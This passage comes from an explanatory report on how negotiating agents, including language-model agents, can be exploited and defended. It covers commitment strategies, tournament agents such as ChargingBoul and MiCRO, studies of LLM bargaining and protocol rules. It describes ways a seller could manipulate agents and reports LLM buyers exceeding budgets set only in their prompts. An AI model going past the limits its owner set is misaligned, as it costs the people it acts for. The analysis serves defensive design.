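An exploitability score therefore means little without its benchmark. An agent can also have a low score and still negotiate badly. A buyer that never offers more than 65 limits the seller's gain to 5, so its exploitability measured against the equal split is −15. But it also loses every deal with a seller whose limit is above 65, so a test of a negotiating agent should include what the agent earned.

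The best reply to an agent is easy to find when the agent follows a one-line formula, but impractical to find when the agent is a language model. For language models, researchers instead test a limited set of opponents, or train one, and measure how well the most successful opponent does. This gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the model is, because an untested opponent might do better.

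### The advantage of committing first

An opponent can exploit agents that adapt to it as well as agents that follow a formula. It can exploit an adaptive agent by refusing to adapt itself.

*Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2002) describes a strategy called Bully. A player using it works out the opponent's best reply to each action, picks the action with the highest payoff for itself given that reply, and repeats it every round whatever the opponent does. If A(i, j) is the Bully player's payoff and B(i, j) is the opponent's, the player chooses the i that maximises A(i, j(i)), where j(i) is the j that maximises B(i, j). Game theorists call such a player a Stackelberg leader.

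In the running example, Bully's actions are fixed prices. If the seller never changes its price, the buyer's best reply is to accept any price below 100, because refusing gets it nothing. So a seller that knows the buyer's limit asks 99 every time.

Littman and Stone tested Bully against programs that used Q-learning, a method that estimates from experience how well each action pays. One of their games was chicken, in which each player can give way or hold firm:

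| | Other player gives way | Other player holds firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You give way | You get 3, other gets 3 | You get 1.5, other gets 3.5 |
| You hold firm | You get 3.5, other gets 1.5 | You get 1, other gets 1 |

Bully always holds firm. Over the last 5,000 of 30,000 rounds, it averaged about 3.4 per round against the learners, compared with about 2.5 for two copies of the simplest learner playing each other. The learners gave way, which is the best reply to an opponent that never does, but they wrongly assumed that their own choices could not change Bully's behaviour.

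Commitment can also help the other side. In another of the games, both players wanted to match each other's choice, and one of the two matching outcomes was better for both. Pairs of the simplest learners often settled on the worse one and averaged about 1.4. Bully stuck to the better choice until the learner matched it, and earned 2.85 out of 3. Bargaining over a price is closer to chicken, because both sides want a deal but prefer different ones.

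Committing is also harder when limits are private. A seller that thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 200 does best with a fixed price of 130. The buyer in the running example would refuse it, and the seller would lose a sale it could have made with some flexibility.

A seller that meets many buyers can build a reputation for not conceding. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* (2024) covers the standard result for one long-lived player facing a series of short-lived ones. As the long-lived player becomes very patient, it earns what it would have by committing first, because the others come to expect its usual action and respond to it. A firm whose selling agent deals with thousands of one-time buyers is in roughly this position if buyers can see the agent's past behavior.

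### What happens when both sides refuse to move?

If both players in chicken use Bully, each gets 1, the worst joint result in the game. A seller that insists on 95 and a buyer that insists on 65 do even worse because they never trade and lose the whole 40.

That risk doesn't necessarily discourage people from using hardliners, agents that make a demand and never lower it. Suppose two flexible agents settle at 80 and gain 20 each. A hardliner gains 35 against a flexible agent and leaves it 5, and two hardliners gain nothing. If a fraction h of all agents are hardliners, the average gains are:

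hardliner: 35 × (1 − h)

flexible agent: 20 × (1 − h) + 5h

An owner does better with a hardliner until h, the share of hardliners, reaches 75%. At that point, 56% of all meetings pair two hardliners and fail, so every agent gains 8.75 on average instead of 20.

Flexible agents could change this by refusing to deal with hardliners. With each refusal, the flexible agent would lose 5 and the hardliner would lose 35. That is a poor choice in a single negotiation, but in a tournament that ranks agents by average gain, it sets the hardliner back far more than the flexible agent.

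### An agent that punishes stubbornness

ChargingBoul, an agent that competed in the 2022 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, uses this reasoning. Its agents exchanged offers covering several terms and met the same opponents repeatedly. According to Shymanski (2025), in *ChargingBoul*, the agent classifies each opponent from the offers it made in their previous negotiation:

1. It divides those offers into an earlier and a later half and counts the distinct offers in each. If the later half contains more, it divides that half in the same way, and continues until the later part no longer contains more.
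2. An opponent that passes five or more of these tests was making most of its new offers extremely late. ChargingBoul classifies it as Boulware.
3. For the remaining opponents, it runs a similar test on how good the offers were. Those whose offers hardly improved are hardliners, and the others are conceders.

ChargingBoul then concedes about as late as a Boulware opponent does. It sets its equivalent of β to 0.2 for an opponent that passed five tests, 0.1 for six and 0.05 for seven. In the last moments of a negotiation with a Boulware opponent, it also lowers its minimum score from 0.5 to 0.3. It does not do this with a hardliner, because in a tournament a failed deal hurts the hardliner more.

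The agent finished second with an average score of 0.724, 0.001 behind the winner. After another team fixed a bug, the organisers reran the tournament and the agent came first. But Shymanski reports that it also ranked first when the agents ran without their learning mechanisms, so its success may come more from conceding late by default than from recognising and punishing particular opponents. In a later test against a different set of agents, it came tenth.

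A hardliner could probably get around the punishment. The test for Boulware opponents counts distinct offers without checking whether they are better for ChargingBoul. A hardliner could repeat one offer for 97% of the negotiation and then send a burst of different offers that are all equally bad for ChargingBoul. Such offers are easy to find when there are several terms to vary. In the next negotiation, ChargingBoul would treat the hardliner as a Boulware opponent and lower its minimum near the end.

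Looking generous in one negotiation could also help a manipulator in the next. ChargingBoul lowers its minimum to 0.4 for opponents it classifies as conceders, to make a deal more likely. A manipulator could concede freely in a low-stakes negotiation, then hold firm in a later one with higher stakes.

### Can software learn to exploit these rules?

A manipulator can learn a reply to a rule by trial and error instead of deriving the best one by hand. In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2020) trained one neural network this way to choose offers and another to decide when to accept. The agents bargained through offers alone, against time-based rules, imitative rules and copies of themselves.

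The networks learned to exploit the time-based agents and the simplest imitator. With more complex imitators, they ended up cooperating, and sometimes used threats to force a fairer result, though carrying them out would have been irrational. Chang reports up to 80% efficiency for accepting offers and 90% for making them. These figures measure how much of the available gain the two sides realised, not how much the networks took from their opponents.

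Tit-for-tat did fairly well here, which seems to conflict with the arithmetic above. It probably did so because Chang's agents divided a fixed amount, so neither could demand more than all of it. If both sides open by claiming everything and then match each other's concessions, they meet at an equal split. The exploit in the running example depends on the seller being free to ask for far more than the buyer could ever pay.

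Chang compares bargaining before a deadline to cliff-walking, a standard exercise in which a learner's most rewarding path runs beside a steep drop. Against the buyer with β = 0.5, a seller can gain 22 by settling in round 8, 30.5 in round 9 and 40 in round 10, but nothing after that. A seller that learns by trying random moves will sometimes miss the deadline, so it may learn to settle in round 9. That would leave the buyer with 9.5, but only because the seller failed to learn to wait until round 10.

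People's habits may be exploitable too, and a manipulator could train an agent on records of past negotiations to look for them. But such records can only show how sellers responded to ordinary buyers. If many buyers used trained agents, sellers might raise their asking prices or stop answering low offers.

### Are language models exploitable in the same way?

A language model has no written formula to solve, so researchers compare it with other strategies. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, 2025) studied nine variants of language models, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, and some simple rules in negotiations to divide items that each side valued differently.

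The researchers treat the choice of agent as a game in its own right. They estimate how well each agent does against each of the others and put the results in a table. They then look for an equilibrium, a mix of agents from which no owner could gain by switching to another agent in the table. An agent's weaknesses show up as gains for the opponent that exploits it best.

OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the least exploitable and offered the best balance of fairness and total gains. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models, which fits the argument about Bully that a rigid opponent can profit from an accommodating one without probing it first. More strategic advice in the prompts reduced the models' most obvious mistakes. The models are now old, and the exploitability scores cover only the opponents that Smithline and colleagues included, so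 a manipulator trained against o3-mini might have done better than Tough.

*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, compares language models' behavior with the equilibrium in games simple enough to solve exactly. The games are auctions, markets and public goods games, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a shared fund. The models conceded too much, gave way to anchoring and strategic pressure, and often produced inefficient results.

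These results support the concern about soft bargaining, but they don't directly show how much an agent would lose under alternating offers. Departing from equilibrium also isn't always a weakness. In a standard public goods game, the equilibrium is to contribute nothing. A model that contributes is exploitable by the formal definition, yet a group of such models earns more than a group of unexploitable ones. Two flexible bargainers that reliably settle at 80 are likewise exploitable but earn more together than two unexploitable ones. Whether their flexibility is a fault depends on how often they meet an opponent that exploits it.

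An agent's share also depends on its opponent's ability. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, covering the division of items, treaty bargaining and shared budgets. More capable models created more total value and took more of it from weaker counterparts. A weaker model can therefore end up with a smaller share even if it follows no rule that its owner could have identified as a flaw and the stronger model did not set out to exploit it.

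## What can the negotiating agent do to protect itself?

The simplest protection is a price limit that the language model cannot override. An ordinary program checks each offer and acceptance before it goes out, and blocks any price above the buyer's limit of 100. The program should then prompt the model for a different move rather than change an offer of 105 to 100, which would give the seller the whole bargaining zone.

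### Why the limit belongs in code

Models sometimes break limits that exist only in their instructions. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle in free text over cars, electronics and property. The buyer's prompt contained a budget, which ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost. These are the violation rates for six of the models:

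| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |

Buyers exceeded their budgets only when the budget was below the retail price. GPT-4o classified whether the buyer had accepted in each conversation, so some of the recorded violations may be classification errors.

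Typed offers remove that ambiguity, but an agent can still agree to a price beyond its limit. The models in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament sent their prices in typed fields, and their prompts required them to check each deal against their limit step by step. GPT-4.1 sellers still sold below cost in 2.3% of the negotiations that had no bargaining zone, mostly when o3 was the buyer. Code that rejected any price below the seller's cost would have blocked all of these sales.

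But the check would not block a purchase at 99, and telling a model its limit may even raise the price it pays. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, buyers with larger budgets won smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the extremes. Part of that gap is inevitable, because a buyer with a small budget can complete only low-priced deals. But some buyers with large budgets paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller their budget when asked. An offers-only protocol prevents that exchange, but a model may still treat its budget as a price to aim for. A designer can therefore keep the real limit in the program and give the model a lower figure.

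### How firm should the last offer be?

If a buyer's final offer equals its limit, a seller can wait for that offer and leave the buyer with no gain. The buyer should therefore also cap its final offer at the lower figure. It will lose some deals this way, because some sellers really can't go that low.

Suppose the buyer values the item at 100 and its sellers' costs are spread evenly from 40 to 120. In the worst case, every seller waits for the buyer's last offer and accepts it if it covers the seller's cost. A final offer of q then succeeds with probability (q − 40)/80, and the buyer's expected gain is

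(q − 40)/80 × (100 − q)

| Final offer | Chance of a deal | Buyer's expected gain | Mutually beneficial trades lost | Expected gain of both sides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 25% | 10 | 67% | 12.5 |
| 70 | 37.5% | 11.25 | 50% | 16.9 |
| 80 | 50% | 10 | 33% | 20 |
| 90 | 62.5% | 6.25 | 17% | 21.9 |
| 100 | 75% | 0 | 0% | 22.5 |

The buyer does best by ending at 70, halfway between the lowest possible cost and its own limit. This loses half of the worthwhile trades but only a quarter of the possible gains, because the lost trades are those with the smallest gains.

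To apply this, the designer replaces 100 with 70 in the time-based rule and has the agent refuse any ask above 70, even in the last round. The seller in the running example, whose limit is 60, can still wait for round 10, but waiting now earns it 10 instead of 40.

The firmer rule also makes the buyer lose deals with sellers that aren't trying to exploit it. For example, a seller might lower its ask from 110 to its limit of 75 on the same schedule as the buyer raises its offers. They would have met at about 85 under the old rule, but under the firmer one the buyer stops at 70 and there is no deal. The buyer misses out on a gain of about 15, and the seller on about 10.

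The buyer doesn't need to know the range of costs exactly. If costs really run from 60 to 120, a final offer of 70 earns the buyer 5 on average, while the best offer, 80, earns 6.7. If costs run from 20 to 120, an offer of 70 earns 15 and the best offer earns 16.

Revising the final offer according to which sellers haven't settled is riskier. Suppose sellers with costs below 60 usually settle early. The remaining sellers have costs from 60 to 120, so a final offer of 80 looks best. But once sellers learn this, one with a cost of 50 will also wait for the 80. The buyer then faces the original mix of sellers with an offer that is too high for that mix.

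### What a backup changes

A buyer with another option can bargain more firmly. If a second shop sells the same item for 90, the buyer still gains 10 when the negotiation fails, so its best final offer falls from 70 to 65.

Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024), in *A Negotiator's Backup Plan*, prove a general version of this result for agents that can make several offers. In their example, Bo wants to agree with Ace on a restaurant:

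| Proposal | Value to Bo | Chance that Ace accepts | Expected value, no backup | Expected value with a backup worth 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sushi | 0.9 | 20% | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Italian | 0.5 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Fast food | 0.3 | 90% | 0.27 | 0.29 |

If Bo has time for only one proposal, Bo should suggest fast food if there is nothing to fall back on, but risk suggesting sushi if there is a meal in the freezer worth 0.2.

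For longer negotiations, the algorithm starts with the backup and repeatedly adds whichever proposal raises the expected value most. The agent then makes these proposals in order, from the best for itself to the worst. If Bo can make two proposals, then without the backup Bo offers sushi and then fast food, but with it Bo offers sushi and then Italian.

The proof assumes that each proposal has a fixed chance of acceptance, whatever has happened before. A seller with a hidden limit doesn't fit that assumption, because if it refuses 70, it would also refuse 65. A manipulator fits it even less well. If the buyer estimates these chances from past refusals, the seller can refuse a few good offers to seem harder to please.

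### Deciding before the first ask arrives

An agent can also protect itself from anchoring by choosing its opening offer, target and final offer before it sees the other side's price. A program can store these numbers so that the model can't revise them after the other side asks for 180. Warnings work less well, as Takenami and colleagues found.

The evidence for planning ahead comes mainly from experiments with people. In studies by Galinsky and Mussweiler and by Tey and colleagues, having a target in mind helped negotiators resist the influence of the other side's numbers.

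Another reason to keep a language model's plan outside the conversation is that the model can lose track of its own position. Oh and colleagues describe a GPT-4o-mini buyer that offered $480, went down to $475 and $450, and then returned to $480 and agreed.

The stored plan should prevent the buyer from paying more than it intended, but not from paying less. If a seller opens at 55, the buyer should take advantage of that even if its target was 65. The plan must also be based on good information. The buyers in Shah and colleagues' study seem to have taken their opening price from their own instructions, so a model that writes its plan after reading its budget may anchor on the budget. A formula like the one above avoids this.

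### Ignoring concessions from absurd prices

A buyer that matches concessions needs a different safeguard. The seller described earlier cut its ask from 200 to 150 and got the buyer to rise from 50 to 100 in return. The buyer can prevent this by setting a ceiling on plausible prices, say 120, and treating every higher ask as 120. The cut from 200 to 150 then counts as no concession.

Under absolute tit-for-tat, the two sides now meet at 85 at most, the midpoint of 50 and 120. Under relative tit-for-tat, they meet at about 77 at most. The ceiling has to come from a source the seller doesn't control, such as past sales, because a seller could inflate its own list price.

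This rule hurts sellers with high costs. A seller with a cost of 90 could previously open at 140 and meet the buyer at 95. With the ceiling in place, the buyer has offered only 80 by the time the seller gets down to 90, so they miss a deal that would have suited both.

If the buyer never withdraws its own concessions, it should also measure each cut from the seller's lowest ask so far. Otherwise the seller could repeatedly raise its ask from 110 to 120, lower it back to 110 and collect a concession of 10 each time.

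### Does it help to be unpredictable?

An agent is harder to study if it randomly varies the size and timing of its concessions. A seller that fits a curve to a buyer's first three offers will estimate the buyer's limit badly if each offer contains a random error. But the errors average out if the seller negotiates with the same buyer many times. If the estimate from one negotiation is typically off by 5, the average over 25 negotiations is off by only about 1.

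More importantly, a seller facing a rule that ends at 100 only has to wait and doesn't need an estimate, even if the steps on the way to 100 are irregular.

Randomising the final offer reduces what the agent earns. In the earlier example, a buyer that ends at 60 half the time and at 80 half the time earns 10 on average, compared with 11.25 for always ending at 70. The seller sees the final offer before deciding whether to accept it, so making the offer unpredictable doesn't affect that decision.

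A random exit is more useful, because it makes waiting risky. Suppose the buyer with β = 0.5 has a 25% chance of leaving after round 9. A seller with a limit of 60 can gain 30.5 by accepting in round 9, or an average of 30 by waiting for round 10, so it should accept. But this works only if the seller knows about the risk. Even then the buyer gains just 9.5, and it loses a quarter of its deals with sellers that wait anyway. None of the experiments described so far tests random concessions or exits against a seller that is trying to learn them.

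### Conceding only in return

MiCRO, short for Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers, is a strategy from 2022 that gives way by the smallest possible step, and only when the other side has made a new offer. Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, describe how it works:

1. Before the talks, the agent lists every possible offer from best to worst for itself. For a buyer that uses whole prices, the list is 0, 1, 2 and so on.
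2. On its turn, it counts how many different offers each side has made. If it has made no more than the other side, it sends the next offer on its list.
3. If it is ahead, it repeats one of its earlier offers at random.
4. It never goes past its reservation price. It accepts an offer that is at least as good for it as the worst one it is currently willing to make.

A seller gains nothing by repeating an ask to this buyer until the deadline, because the buyer repeats itself too. The buyer has no parameters to guess, and it doesn't try to estimate the seller's preferences, so a seller can't mislead it by faking priorities.

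MiCRO has done well in tests. According to *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains Using the MiCRO Benchmark*, it beat the strongest entrants from four years of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition. In the competition itself, it came ninth of 19 in 2022 and second of 15 in 2023. A later analysis of the 2022 entrants found that if every owner used MiCRO, none could gain by switching to another entrant, and that there was no better equilibrium among the entrants.

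The agent placed modestly in 2022 because the competition ranked agents by average score, which rewards those that can exploit weaker opponents. De Jonge (2022) writes in *MiCRO Agent 2022* that the agent "can hardly be exploited" but can't exploit weaker opponents either.

MiCRO is also provably optimal among a class of strategies called "consistent", under conditions that usually hold in the competition. *Tackling the Protocol Problem in Automated Negotiation* (Mohammad, 2025) notes that MiCRO's guarantees of efficiency and a kind of fairness apply to balanced negotiations, in which both sides reach a deal after about the same number of concessions.

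The running example isn't balanced. The protocol allows prices from 0 to 200, so a MiCRO buyer starts at 0 and needs 60 steps to reach the seller's limit, while a seller that starts at 200 needs 100 steps to reach the buyer's. If both move one step at a time, they meet at 100 and the seller gets the entire surplus. If the protocol capped prices at 160, they would meet at 80. The seller can't push the price above the midpoint of the permitted range, because each new offer from the buyer requires a new ask, but that midpoint may still be a terrible price for the buyer.

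Ten rounds are also far too few for steps of 1, so a designer might have the buyer move in steps of 10. This creates a new weakness, because MiCRO concedes one step for each new offer it receives, however small the other side's concession. Even with the range capped at 160, a seller could ask 160, 159, 158 and so on down to 151, and the buyer would raise its offer by 10 each time. The buyer opens at 0 before round 1, so it would offer 100 in response to the tenth ask.

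A seller that really won't move from 95 gets no deal from a MiCRO buyer with time to spare, even though the buyer would have gained 5. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues stress that MiCRO's creators meant it for judging other strategies and test problems, not for practical use.

They also show that a small change can remove the protection. In talks between three or more parties, if MiCRO agents matched whichever counterpart had made the most new offers, two of them would keep conceding to each other while a stubborn third party conceded nothing, and the deal could favour the third. Their version matches the party that has made the fewest new offers, and it outperformed the winners of the 2015, 2017 and 2018 competitions.

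### Can training make a model firmer?

In April 2026, Bergemann and colleagues published an attempt to improve how two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, negotiate. The models were first trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. They were then trained by reinforcement learning, bargaining against GPT-4.1 with rewards based on the results. The researchers tested every version against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which was not used in training. All the agents could send free-text messages.

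The two stages pulled in opposite directions, as these examples show:

| Measure | Opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B buyer's surplus share | GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| | o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| 14B seller's deal rate | GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| | o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |
| 8B seller's losing sales when no zone existed | GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
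| | o3-mini | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

Imitation roughly doubled the surplus share in most conditions. It helped most where the buyer had little room to negotiate. For the lowest-value items, the 8B buyer's share against o3-mini rose from 1.8% to 31.5%. Imitation also made most of the models close fewer deals, except the 8B buyer, which had performed so poorly before that its deal rate rose too. Reinforcement learning raised deal rates again but returned surplus shares to about their original levels.

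Firmer bargaining did not always increase an agent's earnings. Bergemann and colleagues rank models by multiplying surplus share by deal rate. On this measure, the untrained 14B seller scores about 38% against GPT-4.1. After imitation it closed only 49.3% of its deals, so it would have needed to average 78% of the surplus in those deals to match that score. No seller averaged more than 68% in any price bracket after imitation, so the firmer seller almost certainly earned less. However, the 8B buyer's score rose from 12% to about 28%.

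Bergemann and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reward. The outcome reward was zero whether the model walked away from a bad deal or accepted a loss, so training did little to teach it the difference. They recommend explicitly penalizing loss-making deals and training against a wider range of opponents. A limit set in code would block loss-making deals without any training, but it would not restore the model's share of the surplus.

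Oh and colleagues (2026) gave models feedback based on a score called MERIT, in prompts and through fine-tuning, and report higher deal rates for several models. The score adds three parts with similar weights: the buyer's share of the surplus, how closely the purchase matches what the buyer wanted, and how far the buyer brought the price down from the seller's opening price.

An extreme opening inflates the last part. In the running example, a buyer that pays 80 after an opening of 110 scores about 1.04 on the two price-related parts. A buyer that pays 85 after an opening of 180 scores about 1.08, even though it paid more. Within a single negotiation, a lower price still scores higher, so the feedback doesn't reward the buyer for overpaying. But a developer who compared scores across negotiations could miss that high openings were costing the buyer money.

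### Which defences hold against a seller that adapts?

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes its strategy in response. None of the experiments in this section used a seller trained to beat the defence it faced. GPT-4.1 stayed fixed while the Qwen models learned, and it did not search for their weaknesses. MiCRO has come closest to being tested this way. The analysis of the 2022 competition checked whether any rival strategy would do better against it, but the rivals were general-purpose agents.

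For the simple rules, arithmetic gives the highest price that a fully informed seller could get from the buyer in the running example:

| Buyer's defence | Highest price | Other support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit of 100 in code, nothing else | 100 | None needed, since the check is exact |
| Random steps that end at 100 | 100 | None |
| Absolute tit-for-tat with a ceiling of 120 | 85 | None |
| MiCRO with prices from 0 to 160, small steps and enough rounds | 80 | Competitions and a proof for some opponents |
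| Final offer of 70, higher asks refused | 70 | Proof of the best offers when acceptance chances are fixed |

The final offer of 70 resists manipulation because it doesn't depend on anything the seller does during the talks. To raise it, a seller would have to tamper beforehand with the information the buyer's owner used to choose it. If fake listings convinced the owner that sellers' costs run from 80 to 120, the same formula would give a final offer of 90, and a seller with a limit of 60 could get that price by waiting.

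## Which protocol rules reduce these exploits, and what do they cost?

A buyer can set its own final offer, but it can't stop a seller from replying slowly or returning under a new name. The marketplace operator can prevent both by changing the protocol. These rules also restrict honest agents, and some create a new way to exploit the target.

### Limits on each offer

The simplest rule narrows the range of permitted prices. If the protocol in the running example allowed prices from 40 to 120 instead of 0 to 200, the seller couldn't open at 180. This would protect a tit-for-tat buyer in the same way as the buyer's own ceiling on plausible prices. The seller could still fake a limit of 95 or wait for round 10.

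Price bounds prevent some honest trades. An upper bound of 120, for example, rules out a trade between a seller with a limit of 130 and a buyer with a limit of 150. Bounds can also change the price of the trades they allow. Two MiCRO agents meet at the midpoint of the bounds, so bounds of 40 and 120 give a price of 80, while bounds of 40 and 150 give 95. A seller that can influence the bounds can therefore raise the price without making an extreme opening offer.

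A second rule forbids agents to withdraw concessions, so a seller that has asked 110 can't go back to 120. This stops a seller from repeatedly raising and lowering its ask to collect matching concessions, but it doesn't stop a seller from refusing to concede at all. *TERMS-Bench* enforces both this rule and price bounds, yet Zhang and colleagues found that most of their 13 models captured less surplus against the hardball counterpart than against any other. That counterpart also sent messages, so its words may have contributed to this result.

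The rule can even make stubbornness safer. Suppose the buyer offers 80 in round 8 and the seller refuses. The rule prevents the buyer from dropping back to 70 in response, so the seller knows that any later offer will be at least 80. The rule is also hard to apply when offers cover several terms, because identifying a concession requires knowing the seller's preferences.

Other rules restrict repeated offers. Mohammad argues that alternating offers reward agents for wasting time, and cites evaluations in which more than 75% of offers were repeats. In Mohammad's alternative, TAU, an agent that repeats an offer must keep repeating it forever. A price becomes the deal once both sides have proposed it and find it acceptable. Mohammad recommends proposing every unacceptable price first, in random order, and then the acceptable ones from best to worst.

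In the running example, the buyer would use up the 100 prices above its limit and then climb from 0. The seller would use up the 60 prices below its limit and then come down from 200. Both would reach 80 on their 181st offer, whereas MiCRO agents with the same range would meet at 100.

Mohammad reports that this strategy is an equilibrium in many negotiations where neither side knows the other's preferences, but that it reveals more information. By the hundredth offer, the seller could infer the buyer's limit. The seller could then come down to 100 and keep asking for that, and a buyer that kept following the strategy would apparently accept. Mohammad only sketches the equilibrium result, so it isn't clear how the proof deals with this.

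### Sealed offers

If both sides submit a single price at the same moment, the seller can't anchor with an opening offer, fake a series of concessions or exploit a deadline. But both sides still shade their prices, so some worthwhile trades fail, including the one in the running example.

An outsider can reduce the shading by paying a bonus for every deal. With a large enough bonus, an honest price is best whatever the other side does. People respond only partly to the bonus. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* (Parco and Murphy, 2012) describes an earlier experiment in which the bonus improved efficiency but behaviour still fell far short of what the theory predicts.

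Language models don't always respond to such incentives either. Albayaydh and Zhao ran a sealed auction in which the winner paid the second-highest bid, so honest bidding was optimal. The highest valuation was 90. Llama 4 Scout, playing the bidder with that valuation, bid exactly 90 in all 30 runs, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one.

Someone also has to keep the offers sealed. In Albayaydh and Zhao's auction format, each agent first sends a code calculated from its price, then reveals the price, and anyone can check that the two match. If two bargainers did this without an intermediary, the seller could wait for the buyer to reveal its price and then refuse to reveal its own. The seller would get no deal, but it could use what it learned about the buyer's price in a later negotiation. The protocol could discourage this by requiring each side to put down a deposit, which it would lose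 if it refused to reveal its price.

### Ending the talks at random

A known last round gives power to whoever makes the final offer. The protocol can remove that advantage by drawing lots after every refusal to decide whether the talks continue. Suppose they continue with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise end with no deal, and both sides know that the limits are 60 and 100. Let x be the share of the surplus that a proposer can get.

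1. A side that refuses an offer becomes the next proposer if the talks continue, so refusing is worth 0.9x.
2. The proposer must therefore offer the other side 0.9x, and keeps 1 − 0.9x.
3. This must equal x, so x = 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%.

The two sides agree immediately, at a price of 78.9 if the buyer proposes first and 81.1 if the seller does. With a fixed deadline, the last proposer would take almost the whole surplus, so the price would be 61 if the buyer proposed last and 99 if the seller did.

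*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) shows that when impatient bargainers have no deadline, the first proposer's share is (1 − d2)/(1 − d1d2), where d1 and d2 are the two sides' discount factors. If both are 0.9, the share is the same 53%. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares this model with one that replaces impatience with a risk of breakdown. As the impatience or the risk becomes negligible in its respective model, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution, which is 80 here.

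The designer still has to choose the probability:

| Chance of continuing | First proposer's share | Chance that talks survive 12 refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.02% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 28% |
| 0.99 | 50.3% | 89% |

The last column matters because real agents rarely agree immediately. The pair in the first section that settled at 80 in round 7 refused 12 offers before agreeing. With a 0.9 chance of continuing after each refusal, they would have lost the deal 72% of the time.

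A very small risk of breakdown causes a different problem if prices must be whole numbers. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives an example in which two people divide a dollar in whole cents. If their discount factor is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium, because a player loses more by giving up another cent than by waiting a round. By the same reasoning, the threshold for the 40 steps between 60 and 100 is 0.975. The last row of the table therefore holds only if agents can use finer prices.

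The calculation also assumes that both sides are rational, care only about their own expected gain and know each other's limits. The result weakens most when limits are private. If the buyer thinks the seller's limit is 90, it expects to divide a surplus of 10 and will pay about 95. A seller with a limit of 60 would then gain 35 instead of about 20, so it could refuse up to five times to create that belief and still expect to come out ahead. The random end makes this bluff risky, but the seller still has a reason to try it. The random end also makes refusals more informative, as delay does when waiting reduces the gains.

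Private information can also leave the theory without a definite prediction. In one case from the 1989 survey, each round costs the seller 4% of the surplus and the buyer either 6% or 1%, and only the buyer knows which. Unless the seller is more than 80% sure that the buyer's cost is 6%, any share for the seller from 4% to 95% can be an equilibrium. *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information about Time Preferences* (1985) narrows the possibilities to a class that typically contains one equilibrium, but that equilibrium depends on the uninformed side's initial belief, so a manipulator that can influence this belief can still affect the price.

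Ending the negotiation at random does little to protect a buyer who follows a predictable rule. Against the buyer with β = 0.5, the seller should wait from round 9 to round 10 unless the risk of losing the deal is above about 24%. Waiting takes two more refusals, which carry a combined risk of only 19%, so the seller should still wait.

In laboratory experiments, people often ignore the advantages that this theory predicts. Zwick and Mak's *Gaming with Fairness* describes a study in which delay shrank the amount to be divided to 17% of its previous size. The theory predicted that the first proposer would receive 86%, but a model of equal division fitted the results better. A later study that used a risk of breakdown instead of shrinkage had similar results.

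### The right to leave

Giving people the option to quit also changes how they bargain, though in theory it should make no difference. In another experiment that Zwick and Mak describe, pairs divided $20, and each round cost one side $2 and the other 10 cents. Some pairs could also quit, which would leave both sides with only their accumulated costs. By the third game, lower-cost players who moved first got at least 80% of the money in 59% of games without the quit option and in none with it. The higher-cost side quit in only 4 of 108 games.

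Letting a target leave the negotiation may protect it by making a human opponent more cautious, but it won't deter a program that knows the target never leaves.

The timing of the exit matters too. If an agent can leave only in reply to an offer, its counterpart can always improve that offer first. If it can leave as soon as the other side refuses, it can turn an ordinary offer into an ultimatum. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein report that the threat is then credible in some equilibria but not in others. Allowing exits only in reply to an offer avoids this problem and has few drawbacks.

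### Separate clocks and extendable deadlines

Slow replies work because both sides share a clock. The protocol can instead give each side its own clock, as in chess. Suppose each side has 30 seconds, and the buyer needs 3 seconds per reply while the seller stalls for 17. The buyer has time for ten replies, but by stalling the seller limits itself to one.

The protocol must also specify what happens when one side's time runs out. If the talks end for both sides, the seller can still threaten the buyer by letting its own clock run down. If the other side gets to make a final offer instead, stalling puts an agent at a disadvantage, but faster agents gain bargaining power. A simple program could then beat a language model that needs time to think, and a seller might try to slow down the buyer's connection.

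An extendable deadline can stop an agent from making an ultimatum in the last few seconds, which separate clocks don't prevent. Online auctions provide evidence that such a rule changes behaviour. Roth and Ockenfels (2002) compared auctions on eBay, which ended at a fixed time, with auctions on Amazon, which continued until ten minutes had passed without a bid. Late bidding was much more common on eBay. Experienced bidders were more likely than inexperienced ones to bid late on eBay, but less likely to on Amazon.

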